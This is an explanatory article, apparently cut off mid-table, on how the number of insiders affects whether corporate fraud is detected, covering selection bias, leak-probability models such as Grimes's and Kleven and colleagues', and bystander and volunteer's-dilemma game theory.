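# How the number of insiders affects whether corporate wrongdoing is detected

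## Insiders, detection and the problem of hidden fraud

Corporate wrongdoing is lawbreaking or serious deception committed through a company. It includes faked safety tests, false accounts, bribery, theft from an employer, and cartels, which are secret agreements between competing firms to fix prices or share markets. Colleagues usually help, notice or hear about it later, and any of them could report it to a manager, a regulator or a newspaper. Economists, psychologists and management scholars have asked whether wrongdoing is more likely to be detected when more people know about it.

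Each additional person who knows about a fraud might talk, but people who know that others know may leave the talking to someone else. The organiser can also divide the work so that few of the helpers see what it is for. The number of insiders now matters in a new, practical way because AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing software or keeping accounts, with little supervision) can do some of the jobs in which people used to come across wrongdoing.

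### Who counts as an insider

A hypothetical company of 1,500 people makes battery packs for houses. The packs overheat, and the new model will fail the fire-safety test it must pass before going on sale. The head of engineering orders staff to get round the test. One programmer writes code that lowers the charging current whenever the pack is connected to the test rig. A second programmer, who thinks she is working on calibration, writes the part that detects the rig. A technician sees that packs run several degrees cooler in the laboratory than in customers' homes. A sales manager hears the whole story from the first programmer over dinner.

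An insider is a person inside or working for the company who knows enough about the wrongdoing to reveal it. The head of engineering and the first programmer are insiders who help carry it out, which also makes them participants. The sales manager is a witness, an insider who knows but takes no part. The technician is a borderline case. A few odd temperatures reveal nothing, but once he suspects the software, his logs could lead a regulator to it, even if he never learns who gave the order. The second programmer did essential work for the fraud but is not an insider, because she knows nothing that would reveal it. Dividing knowledge in this way is usually called compartmentalization.

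The company has 1,500 employees, three or four insiders, two participants and perhaps one person, the head of engineering, who understands the whole fraud, including what the company told the regulator. Accounts of real scandals often give just one of these numbers. Prosecutors name the participants they can charge, and a journalist may report the size of the department, but neither figure is the number of people who could have spoken up.

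An insider who deliberately reports the wrongdoing is a whistleblower. In the most widely used definition, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), whistleblowers are current or former members of an organisation who disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. They lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, may stay anonymous, and may hold a job, such as internal auditor, that includes a duty to report. Some scholars at the time counted only disclosures outside the organisation, but Near and Miceli included internal complaints, partly because nobody had yet compared the two. Their wider definition suits the study of detection better, because a report to the right director can end a fraud just as a newspaper story can.

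Participants in wrongdoing can also be whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people for original information that leads to penalties above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency reduced four awards that year because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

Detection happens when someone able to stop or punish the wrongdoing learns of it. The technician's logs lead to detection if they reach a board member who knew nothing, but not if they get no further than the head of engineering, who already knew. Exposure is detection by people outside the company, such as a regulator, a court or the public.

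Firms detect far more misconduct than ever becomes public. *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) examined confidential records from several large multinational firms and found that each had substantiated, on average, more than two cases of financial misconduct per week. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* compares Soltes's figure of 121 cases a year with one every four years and four months in the public record, a ratio of more than 500 to one. These were a few very large firms, and many of the internal cases were presumably too small to interest a regulator. Still, research based only on public scandals misses most of the misconduct that is detected.

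### Four quantities

Near and Miceli break whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the person who complained. Their account begins with an observer inside the organisation, so it leaves out frauds that outsiders find without an insider's help. Once those are included, the chance of detection depends on how many people know, how likely each of them is to speak, how likely the recipient of a report is to believe it and act, and how likely outsiders are to find the wrongdoing on their own.

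Arguments about large conspiracies often fail to separate the number of insiders from the chance that each one reports. Suppose 40 people know of a fraud, each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and one report in four leads to action. That gives 40 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.2 effective reports a year. With 80 insiders and the same individual chance, the figure doubles to 0.4. If being in a larger group makes each person half as likely to report, it stays at 0.2. Much of the research on the subject concerns how far each insider's chance of reporting falls as the number of insiders rises.

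The per-person leak rate is the chance that one insider reveals the secret in a given period, whether deliberately or by accident. For example, a sales manager might leak it by forwarding the wrong email, without intending to blow the whistle.

Speaking up also does little good if nobody listens. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 48 individuals. The number of awards doesn't show how many tips were true, because awards come years after the tip and go only to people whose information led to large penalties. The number of tips does give an idea of how many others a true report may be mixed in with. Insiders seem to consider whether a report will be acted on before they make one. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80 percent of respondents put the prospect of getting results among their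 two most important reasons for reporting, while about 40 percent chose protection from retaliation. If so, a company that ignores reports will receive fewer of them, and the second and third quantities will fall together.

Outsiders may detect fraud without any insider's help. A fire investigator could take apart a burnt battery pack, find the code, and expose the scheme even if every insider kept quiet. Such detection is often a by-product of other work. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research of an early draft on large American frauds, suggests that information about fraud is so scattered that official investigators have difficulty finding it. The people who reveal fraud tend to be those who come across it in the normal course of business and have no strong reason to keep quiet. Some are employees, while others, such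 as financial analysts and journalists, never worked for the company.

### Fraud against the employer and fraud by the company

An insider's prospects depend heavily on who commits the fraud. In occupational fraud, the employer is the victim. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) of 2,402 cases its members had investigated, defines it as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. Brandt, in *Occupational Crime*, gives the example of a Bank of Montreal manager who pleaded guilty in one of the largest banking frauds in Canadian history. The bank's directors had strong reason to want anyone who knew about the fraud to report it.

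When a company commits fraud, as in the faked battery test, the victims are outsiders such as investors, customers or the state. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treat such fraud mainly as misrepresentation. Legal practice also requires that the falsehood be material and intentional, but they concede that they cannot establish intent, because the companies in their data settled before any verdict. Strictly, then, they count alleged fraud. Their count includes cases in which the books were accurate but the company did not disclose an illegal source of its income. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, for failing to disclose that its revenues depended on price-fixing.

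The difference matters most for the third quantity. Whistleblowers in the ACFE's cases who reported to a person rather than a hotline most often went to their direct supervisor (32 percent). That is a sensible first step for someone who has caught a colleague padding invoices, but the battery technician who tells his supervisor starts his report up a chain of command that ends with the head of engineering.

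His position is probably common. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 American companies that the SEC accused of falsifying their accounts, in enforcement documents from 1998 to 2007. In 89 percent of cases the SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both for some level of involvement. Being named does not prove involvement, and within two years of the end of the SEC's investigation, about 20 percent of these executives had been indicted and just over 10 percent convicted. The SEC may also find it easier to pursue the people who answer for the accounts. Even allowing generously for both points, an employee of such a company who reported upwards had a good chance of telling someone who already knew. The SEC does not require whistleblowers to report internally first, although doing so can raise their award.

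The two kinds of fraud overlap. A division head who invents sales to earn a bonus cheats both the employer and the shareholders. The ACFE includes falsified accounts in its data, where they make up 6 percent of cases. Those cases ran for a median of 24 months before detection, compared with 12 months for all cases. Beasley and colleagues also found a median of 24 months. One plausible reason for the longer duration is that senior people can more easily keep a fraud going, but neither source isolates the cause. Results about the number of insiders in embezzlement may not apply to frauds that a company's leaders know about.

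### The selection problem

In the ACFE's data, frauds lasted a median of 12 months before detection, whether they involved one perpetrator, two, or three or more. This does not necessarily mean that extra people make no difference to detection.

That inference has several flaws. The ACFE counted only perpetrators, not witnesses. Frauds by larger groups were also much bigger, with a median loss of $324,000 for three or more perpetrators against $55,000 for one, so they may have differed in how visible they were and in how well the group could defeat the company's controls. The most serious flaw is that investigators had caught every one of these frauds. Hidden fraud, which nobody has detected, is absent from this and every other count of known cases. The ACFE itself says that its cases do not represent all occupational fraud.

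Dyck and colleagues write the relation as a formula. If F stands for a firm committing fraud, then

Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) / Pr(caught | F)

The share of firms that commit fraud equals the share that commit fraud and get caught, divided by the chance that a fraud gets caught. Anyone can look up the first figure, but the second cannot be estimated from known cases alone. Dyck and colleagues estimate it at about one third for large American companies. To learn how the number of insiders affects detection, a researcher would need to know the chance of getting caught separately for frauds with three, thirty and three hundred insiders.

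An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose investigators know of 100 frauds, 80 of them with fewer than ten insiders and 20 with ten or more. The two scenarios below would both produce that record.

| Insiders per fraud | Known frauds | Hidden frauds, world A | Share detected, world A | Hidden frauds, world B | Share detected, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 80 | 320 | 20% | 80 | 50% |
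| 10 or more | 20 | 5 | 80% | 180 | 10% |

Large conspiracies are fragile in world A, where four out of five come to light, and durable in world B, where only one in ten does. The known cases are identical in both worlds, so a researcher cannot work out which one she lives in by studying those 100 files further.

Reasoning from famous scandals can lead people to overestimate or underestimate how likely large conspiracies are to be detected. People can name only the conspiracies that have come to light, whether large or small, so the exposure of every large one they know of doesn't show that large conspiracies are doomed. Some famous ones ran for a decade with hundreds of people in the know, but this doesn't show that large groups keep secrets well, because plots that leak in their first week seldom grow into scandals that anyone studies.

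Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration ...* (2017) models this problem for price-fixing cartels. In any year, a cartel may collapse by itself, with probability λ, or the authorities may discover it, with probability ρ. If λ and ρ are the same for all cartels, the discovered ones are a representative sample, and the average duration of both groups is 1/(λ + ρ − λρ) years. If cartels differ only in how easily the authorities can find them, the easily found ones are overrepresented, and because discovery cuts their lives short, known cases understate how long cartels last. Known cases overstate duration if cartels differ only in stability, because the less stable ones tend to collapse before anyone notices them.

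Even in the simplest version, the share of cartels that escape discovery remains unknown. Data on discovered cartels yield only the yearly chance that a cartel ends, whether through discovery or collapse, which well-known studies put at around 15 percent. If a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as a live one, the share that escapes is 1 − ρ/0.15, where ρ is the yearly chance of discovery. About 7 percent of cartels escape if ρ is 14 percent, and 80 percent escape if ρ is 3 percent. Both values fit the data. Many economists, including Harrington by his own admission, had mistaken the 15 percent for the chance of getting caught.

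Studying only convicted cartels turned out to distort estimates of cartel length only slightly. American cartels that began between 1961 and 1984 and ended in conviction lasted 5.8 years on average. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Are Antitrust Officials Using a Flawed Framework to Find Cartels?*, Harrington said the average for all cartels was probably between 5.2 and 6.8 years. This finding does not extend to the number of insiders. Harrington and Wei suggest that a cartel of more firms is easier to discover, because more people might expose it, deliberately or by accident. They suggest it is also more likely to collapse, because each firm gains more by cheating on the others. Easier discovery would make large cartels overrepresented in the record, while quicker collapse would make them underrepresented, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

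### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem of hidden fraud. Probability models calculate what a given leak rate implies for a group of any size, but their results are only as reliable as the rate they assume. Game theory can explain why a person might keep quiet when others also know. Laboratory experiments can change the number of people who know while holding everything else fixed, which is close to impossible in a real company. However, volunteers with a few dollars at stake are a poor stand-in for employees who depend on their salaries.

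Counts of who exposed known frauds show which routes have worked, but they are fully subject to the selection problem, as are data on the size and duration of conspiracies. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the reward for speaking up or the scrutiny that certain firms face, provide the best evidence on hidden fraud, but they rarely include a count of the people who knew. Theory and network studies of compartmentalization examine how organisers limit what each person sees and how much this hinders the work. They provide little evidence on how often real companies succeed in limiting knowledge this way. Case histories are the richest source on who knew what and why they stayed silent, though they cover only a few famous scandals.

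## Mathematical models of how leak risk grows with the number of insiders

The simplest model gives every insider the same chance, written ε (epsilon), of revealing the secret in a given period, and assumes that each acts independently of the rest. One insider stays silent with probability 1 − ε, two with probability (1 − ε)², and N with probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance P that at least one of them reveals the secret is then

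P = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

If ε is 1 percent a year, there is a 3.9 percent chance that at least one of the four insiders at the battery company will reveal the secret within a year. With ten insiders the chance would be 9.6 percent, with 100 it would be 63 percent, and with 500 it would be over 99 percent. The risk grows almost in proportion to N at first, then flattens, because the hundredth insider makes a difference only if the other ninety-nine have kept quiet.

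The 0.2 effective reports a year calculated earlier for 40 insiders is an average, which differs slightly from a probability. Each insider had a 0.5 percent chance of making a report that led to action, so P is 18 percent for one year. Over five years it is 63 percent, because 40 people have as many chances to report in five years as 200 people have in one.

The formula holds ε fixed as N grows, but diffusion of responsibility (each person's tendency to act less when others could act instead) would lower ε. It also treats insiders as independent, although they work for the same boss.

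### Tax evasion in firms with many employees

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, built the formula into a model of firms that cheat on tax. They wanted to explain why people in rich countries cheat far less than the standard economic model of evasion, which dates from 1972, predicts. That model treats cheating as a gamble against an audit, and audits are rare and fines are low. The US tax authority estimated in 2012 that people evaded tax on 56 percent of income that nobody else reported to the government, and on less than 5 percent of income that an employer, bank or other third party reported in detail.

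An employer and its staff could agree to report the same false wage, so reporting by employers doesn't obviously prevent tax evasion. Kleven and colleagues show that if everyone could make a binding promise of silence, they would all report wages of zero and share the tax savings.

In the model by Kleven and colleagues, the agreement breaks down because of business records. A family shop can run on cash and memory, but a large firm needs accurate accounts and payroll lists to function. It may keep a second, false set of books for the tax inspector, but many employees work with the true set, and any one of them can hand it over as proof. The model assumes that one such disclosure always leads to a successful audit, and that without one the government finds nothing.

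In the first version of the model, employees reveal the truth for reasons the firm cannot predict. One quarrels with the boss, a new recruit has moral objections, or somebody gives the inspector the wrong set of books by mistake. The model uses these quantities:

- N is the number of employees, all of whom know about the evasion (the owner counts as one of them).
- ε is the chance that any one of them reveals it.
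- τ (tau) is the tax rate.
- θ (theta) is the fine, as a fraction of the tax evaded. If θ is 1, a firm that gets caught pays the tax it owed and the same amount again.

Hiding one more dollar of wages saves τ for certain. With probability P it costs τ(1 + θ), the tax plus the fine. Evasion therefore pays only while P(1 + θ) is less than 1, and the tax rate drops out. Putting in the formula for P and solving for N gives the firm size at which evasion stops paying:

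N = log(θ/(1 + θ)) / log(1 − ε)

The firm hides everything if it is smaller than this size and nothing otherwise. With θ = 1, evasion is no longer profitable once the chance of a leak reaches one half. That takes about 69 employees if ε is 1 percent and about 693 if ε is 0.1 percent.

| Fine (θ) | Chance of a leak at which evasion stops paying | Employees needed, ε = 1% | Employees needed, ε = 0.1% |
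|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | about 160 | about 1,610 |
| 1 | 50% | about 69 | about 693 |
| 3 | 25% | about 29 | about 288 |

Even a small fine and a small ε will deter a large enough firm. Kleven and colleagues use this result to explain why people pay their taxes despite weak enforcement. Danish audit data on firms of different sizes fit the prediction.

The threshold depends a good deal on the assumption about proof. If only one disclosure in four led to action, the effective ε would fall from 1 percent to 0.25 percent, and the threshold would rise from 69 employees to 277. The model also assumes that everyone on the payroll knows about the fraud. For the battery company, N therefore has to be the four insiders rather than the 1,500 employees, and four is far below any threshold in the table.

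#### Deterrence and detection counts

In this model, large firms are honest because they expect to be caught, so their insiders have no evasion to expose. Suppose that θ is 1 and ε is 1 percent in every firm in a country. All the tax frauds in the court files will then come from firms with fewer than 69 employees, where the chance of a leak was below one half. A researcher who read those files would find no case of an insider exposing a large firm and might conclude that insiders matter only in small ones, even though the threat from insiders is strongest in the large firms missing from the files.

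The same thing happens to a lesser degree when deterrence is partial. Suppose that doubling the number of insiders raises the chance of getting caught from 20 to 40 percent, and that this deters half of the would-be offenders, cutting the share of firms that commit fraud from 10 to 5 percent. The number of known frauds would stay at 2 per 100 firms, so counts of detected cases would show no effect of insiders even though fraud had halved.

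This kind of deterrence works only if managers know roughly how likely their staff are to leak. Managers who overestimate their employees' loyalty will commit frauds that the model rules out, and some of those frauds will appear in the records of detected cases.

#### Paying insiders to speak

In the second version, employees leak only when it pays them to, never by accident or on principle. The government gives whistleblowers a share δ (delta) of everything it recovers, fines included. An employee who speaks up has to pay her own evaded tax and the fine on it, but collects δ of the total recovered from the whole firm. If the others are keeping quiet, she will too only if her share of the firm's hidden income is at least δ. The secret holds only if this is true of every employee. Because the N employees' shares add up to one, they can all be at least δ only if N is no greater than 1/δ.

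Evasion fails when a firm has more than 1/δ people, where δ is the reward rate. With a reward of 15 percent, 1/δ is 6.7, so evasion fails in a firm of seven. With a reward of 30 percent it fails in a firm of four, and with a reward of only 1 percent it fails in a firm of 101. The result doesn't depend on the tax rate or the size of the fine. The lowest-paid employee is the most likely to talk because they have the least income to hide, so a firm can sustain more evasion if it pays everyone about the same.

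In this version, more insiders make silence harder to keep for a different reason than in the first. Each employee's stake becomes a smaller fraction of the total fraud, while the reward for reporting grows with the fraud's total size.

A threshold of seven is much too low for real firms. Kleven and colleagues describe the American programme that pays whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent as applying to evasion above $2 million, and few firms with seven employees could evade that much. More importantly, the threshold ignores what a whistleblower loses by speaking up. Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that she may lose her job and fall out with her colleagues, and that evasion then becomes unsustainable only in larger firms. They give no figures, but we can use their model to work out an example. Suppose that each employee evades $5,000 of tax, that θ is 1, and that speaking up costs the whistleblower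 $100,000 in lost earnings. The government recovers $10,000 per employee and pays her $1,500 of it. Her reward must cover the $10,000 she owes and the $100,000 in lost earnings, so she gains only if the firm has at least 74 employees, about ten times the original threshold.

Employees who have already lost their jobs have less to lose by exposing their employer. Kleven and colleagues note that Japan lets laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions, and that these claims reveal the unpaid contributions.

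In most corporate wrongdoing, ordinary insiders hide no income of their own and get no direct share of the proceeds. They would therefore report for a smaller reward than the employees in the model, who owe tax and a fine if they report. But they risk losing their wages, and they may find it hard to see how much money is at stake.

### Estimating the leak rate from exposed secrets

Kleven and colleagues don't say how large ε is, and their argument only requires it to be above zero. Judging whether 50 or 5,000 insiders can keep a secret requires a numerical estimate. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) provides the best-known one. Grimes, a physicist working in cancer research, wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings, by estimating how long so many people could have kept quiet.

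His formula adds time to the basic model. If p is the per-person leak rate for one year and N people know throughout, the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L(t) = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N gives the risk for a single year, and the rest of the formula converts that yearly risk into a cumulative one. Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched the course of syphilis in Black men and withheld penicillin even after it was known to work. Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. The third was the use of unsound forensic methods at the FBI's laboratory, which the chemist Frederic Whitehurst exposed. For each scandal, Grimes assumed that the chance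 of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time it was exposed, and solved for p.

| Scandal | People counted as knowing | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 (all NSA staff) | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 (recent officer numbers for the whole health service) | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 (modern forensic staff) | 6 | 245 |

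He used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, to make the conspiracies as likely as possible to stay secret. Even at that rate, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A suppressed cancer cure known to 714,000 drug-company employees would have reached the same chance of exposure in 3.2 years, and a vaccine cover-up by 22,000 public health officials in about 35 years.

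Grimes also gave the group sizes at which the chance of exposure reaches 5 percent within a given time. These are 2,531 people for five years, 1,257 for ten and 125 for a century. *Too many minions spoil the plot*, a press summary from Oxford University, presents these as the most people a plot can include if it is to last, but a group of 1,257 has a 95 percent chance of keeping its secret for ten years.

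Read properly, the model is rather encouraging for conspirators of the size that companies could muster. For 1,000 insiders over ten years,

1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^1,000 ≈ 0.0041, and L(10) = 1 − e^(−0.041) ≈ 4 percent

A conspiracy of 1,000 people would have an even chance of exposure only after about 170 years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 or more "quickly become untenable". In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross made the same calculation for 100 people and found a 4 percent chance of a leak in a century, rising to 95 percent after about 7,327 years.

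Using the same rate in the tax model would make insiders almost irrelevant. With θ = 1, a firm would need about 169,000 employees before evasion became unprofitable, compared with about 2,800 at the FBI rate.

#### How good is the estimate?

Four in a million is very unlikely to be the rate for companies. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, argues that people gossip too much for the rate to be this low. He also objects that Grimes had only three cases and guessed the number of people in each. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a discussion on the journal's website cited here under a reader's pseudonym, Robbins added that one of the three rates is more than 50 times the others. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the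 lowest. That is a fair defence of a paper about moon-landing hoaxes, but the three rates differ too much to provide a realistic figure. For 1,000 insiders over ten years, the PRISM rate gives a 4 percent chance of a leak and the FBI rate gives 89 percent.

The head counts are the weakest part of the leak-rate estimates. Robbins thinks that hundreds or even tens of people may have known about PRISM, and Grimes himself says that the real number was probably far below 30,000. If it was 300, the leak rate is a hundred times higher, and a secret shared by 1,000 insiders would have a 97 percent chance of being exposed within ten years. The estimates for PRISM and Tuskegee are therefore close only by coincidence, since both use staff totals instead of the number of people who knew.

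Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, accepts generous counts of insiders for the known scandals, where they lower the estimated leak rate, but objects to counting whole workforces again for the suspected plots. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, suggests that a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people able to reveal it. Overcounting insiders in both the scandals and the plots partly cancels out. If only one employee in a hundred knew in every case, the true leak rate per insider would be a hundred times higher and the true number of insiders a hundred times lower, so the result would hardly change. Grimes in effect estimated a leak rate per employee of an organisation with a secret, which applies only to organisations where about the same fraction of staff know.

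Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, argues that a small group could not keep a scientific fraud secret, because other scientists would check the claims and discover it. This argument is somewhat persuasive for climate science, but not very persuasive for a company's private test data, which outsiders may never see.

The selection problem biases the estimate in the opposite direction, upward, because all three secrets came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging toupees by the ones you notice, which are bound to be the bad ones. Grimes concedes that the selection may inflate p but thinks his other choices more than make up for it. He adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out fast, but Watergate was also selected because it was exposed. If PRISM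 was the only one of ten similar programmes to be exposed within six years, the chance of exposure was nearer 10 percent than the 50 percent he assumed, and the leak rate falls to about 0.6 in a million. His figure is therefore not a true lower bound, even with the inflated head count.

Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee study from 1947, when penicillin became the known cure, although the health service had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years would lower the leak rate to 2.6 in a million, below Grimes's supposed minimum. Hagen treats the case as proof that several thousand people can keep a secret for four decades, but the health service published its findings in medical journals throughout, so the study was hardly secret. Even a real secret lasting that long would not refute the model, because the formula gives 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance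 of keeping one for 40 years.

Hagen also objects that Grimes assumes any leak brings the conspiracy down, a point more useful for thinking about companies. The assumption is plainly false. A technician at the telephone company AT&T reported its cooperation with the NSA in 2006, and two NSA employees also raised the alarm, but they had little effect until Snowden came forward with documents. Buxtun tried several times before the press took up his story, and Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors. The estimate still largely holds because Grimes dated each case by the disclosure that succeeded. His p is best understood as the chance that a person speaks multiplied by the chance that speaking succeeds. Proof seems to have greatly raised the second chance, as it does in the tax model.

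Dentith points out that none of the three men who exposed these scandals was a conspirator. This is a reason to count witnesses as well as participants in the formula's N. Hagen makes much the same correction, noting that all three worked inside the institutions (Snowden worked for a contractor).

Grimes's mathematics also contained an error in the curves for conspiracies whose members gradually die. The probability that the secret had come out rose for some decades and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. The commenter nmrqip reported the error on the journal's website and credited another reader, Adam Jacobs, with pointing it out. For a one-off event with no later recruits, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) raised the limit for a 5 percent risk of exposure within ten years from about 650 people to about 1,328. The results for groups of constant size did not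 change.

Those results also have a flaw, though it matters only for enormous groups. The formula uses the yearly chance of at least one leak where it should use the average number of leaks per year. A chance cannot exceed one, so under the formula no conspiracy of any size can reach a 95 percent risk of exposure in under three years. When Grimes redid the calculation in weeks for COVID-19, a plot by 887,000 drug-company employees reached 95 percent in 45 weeks, compared with 3.2 years for the 714,000 in the earlier paper. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit.

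The evidence from these scandals supports the idea that leak risk in companies rises with the number of insiders, but not any particular estimate of that risk. Hagen, the most thorough of the critics, agrees that a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, other things being equal. There are reasons to expect company employees to leak more than NSA staff, who face prison for it, but none of the three cases involves a company's own secret.

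#### Lasting long enough

The philosopher David Coady, whose argument Hagen takes up, argues that a secret plan can succeed even if it is later exposed. Many secrets need to last only until the plan has worked. An executive who inflates profits to sell the company needs silence until the sale goes through. In the example of 40 insiders, each with a 0.5 percent chance per year of making an effective report, the risk of exposure is 63 percent over five years but only 5 percent over three months.

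Hagen mentions the possible reply that late exposure is still exposure, and that this is what matters when judging an old conspiracy theory. A better reply for corporate wrongdoing is that the fine in the tax model deters firms because it applies to all the tax they evaded, whenever the leak comes. Coady's point holds for people who can put the money, or themselves, out of reach before the leak.

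### When a whole firm keeps quiet

Insiders in the same company don't decide independently whether to report wrongdoing, because they share managers, lawyers and a pay system, and have all seen what happened to the last person who complained. Kleven and colleagues give organised crime as an extreme case, where threats of severe retaliation keep people silent. They doubt that ordinary firms can do the same, but a firm can give most of its staff the same reason to keep quiet without using violence.

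Suppose that a fraction q of firms manage to silence everyone, while insiders in the rest act independently. The chance that an insider reveals the fraud becomes

P = (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − ε)^N)

The second factor approaches one as N grows, so P approaches but never exceeds 1 − q. If half of all firms silence all their insiders, the probability of detection by insiders stays below 50 percent however many insiders there are.

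The average leak rate does not show this. In both columns of the table below, the average leak rate among insiders is 1 percent. In the first column, every firm has that rate. In the second, insiders at half the firms never leak, and insiders at the other half leak at a rate of 2 percent.

| Insiders | All firms alike | Half of firms silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
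| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

With ten insiders the difference is trivial, but with a thousand it halves the chance of detection. Surveys that ask individual employees whether they would report wrongdoing measure roughly the average, so they can't distinguish between the two columns on their own.

Shared silence also weakens deterrence. With θ = 1, evasion stops paying when the chance of a leak reaches one half. A manager who sees an even chance that his whole staff will stay silent will always put the leak risk below that level, however many people he employs. Adding employees can eventually deter a manager only if 1 − q is greater than 1/(1 + θ). With a fine of three times the evaded tax, a large enough staff would deter this manager, but not one who is sure that his staff will say nothing.

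It also changes what one should infer from a long silence. If 100 insiders act independently and each have a 1 percent chance of leaking per year, the chance of exposure is 63 percent in every year that the secret survives to. In the mixed case, the chance is 43 percent in the first year. A year without a leak raises the probability that the firm is one of the silent ones from 50 to 88 percent, so the chance of exposure in the second year drops to 10 percent. In the mixed case, the assumption that someone would have talked by now is therefore least reliable for the secrets that have lasted longest.

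Insiders can also encourage each other to speak. In the reward model, once one employee has reported a fraud to the government, all the others do better by joining in for a share of the money. Their reports may help the first one to be believed, but this effect doesn't expose fraud in a firm where nobody reports first. The ceiling on detection therefore rises only if outsiders can find some of these frauds without an insider's help. If outsiders independently found one fraud in five, the ceiling in the half-silent case would rise from 50 to 60 percent.

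## Game theory and laboratory experiments on speaking up when others also know

The independent-leak formula leaves out diffusion of responsibility. If each insider keeps quiet because she expects another to report the fraud, a secret that ten people know could be safer than one that a single person knows.

### The bystander effect and the volunteer's dilemma

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an epileptic seizure. Subjects were less likely to call for help if they believed others were also witnessing it than if they believed they were alone. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* credits them with first documenting the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others could help instead. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) cites two reviews covering more than two hundred experiments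 in total. People were less likely to help in groups than alone in 89 percent of the studies in one review and 70 percent in the other.

Those percentages describe each individual bystander, but the person having the seizure, like a regulator waiting for a tip, needs only one of them to act. If a lone bystander helps half the time and each member of a group of five helps only 20 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of the five helps is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The victim is still better off with the group.

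Economists study the same problem through the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985. Everyone in a group gains a benefit b if at least one of them volunteers. Each volunteer bears a cost c, which is smaller than b. A second volunteer adds no benefit, so each player hopes that someone else will volunteer. Twenty years earlier, the economist Mancur Olson had concluded, in a passage that *Let George Do It* quotes, that larger groups are less likely to provide even a minimal amount of something that benefits all their members. The standard solution of Diekmann's game leads to the same conclusion. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) explains that adding players makes each of them less likely to volunteer, and also makes it less likely that anyone volunteers at all.

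### When a second witness helps

Diekmann's game assumes that everyone would speak up if they were alone, so it poorly describes a company in which many people would keep quiet about a fraud even if nobody else could report it. Campos-Mercade's model adds such people. Each of n witnesses decides whether to speak, at the same time as the others and without consulting them. A share γ (gamma) of people are willing, meaning that they value the outcome more than what they would lose by speaking. The rest never speak. Witnesses know γ but not which of their colleagues are willing.

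For whistleblowing, b is the value a willing witness places on seeing the fraud stopped, whether for money or for her conscience, and c is what she loses by speaking. She gets b − c for certain if she speaks, but if she keeps quiet, she gets b only when somebody else speaks. So speaking is worthwhile if the chance that nobody else speaks is at least c/b.

Suppose that all willing witnesses speak. The chance that none of the other n − 1 witnesses does so is (1 − γ)^(n−1), and this is at least c/b when

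γ ≤ 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Under this condition, every willing witness is certain to speak, so the chance that the group reveals the fraud is 1 − (1 − γ)^n, as in the independent-leak formula.

If γ is higher, they cannot all speak for certain, because each would then prefer to rely on the others. Nor can they all stay silent, because each would then prefer to speak. The model settles where a willing witness is indifferent, with the chance that nobody else speaks exactly equal to c/b. If p is the chance that a randomly chosen witness speaks, then (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. The group's chance, 1 − (1 − p)^n, becomes

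1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The share of willing people has dropped out. A larger share only makes each of them more inclined to wait for the rest.

The table uses c/b = 0.5, so that speaking costs a willing witness half of what the outcome is worth to her.

| Witnesses | Chance that someone speaks, γ = 5% | Chance that someone speaks, γ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
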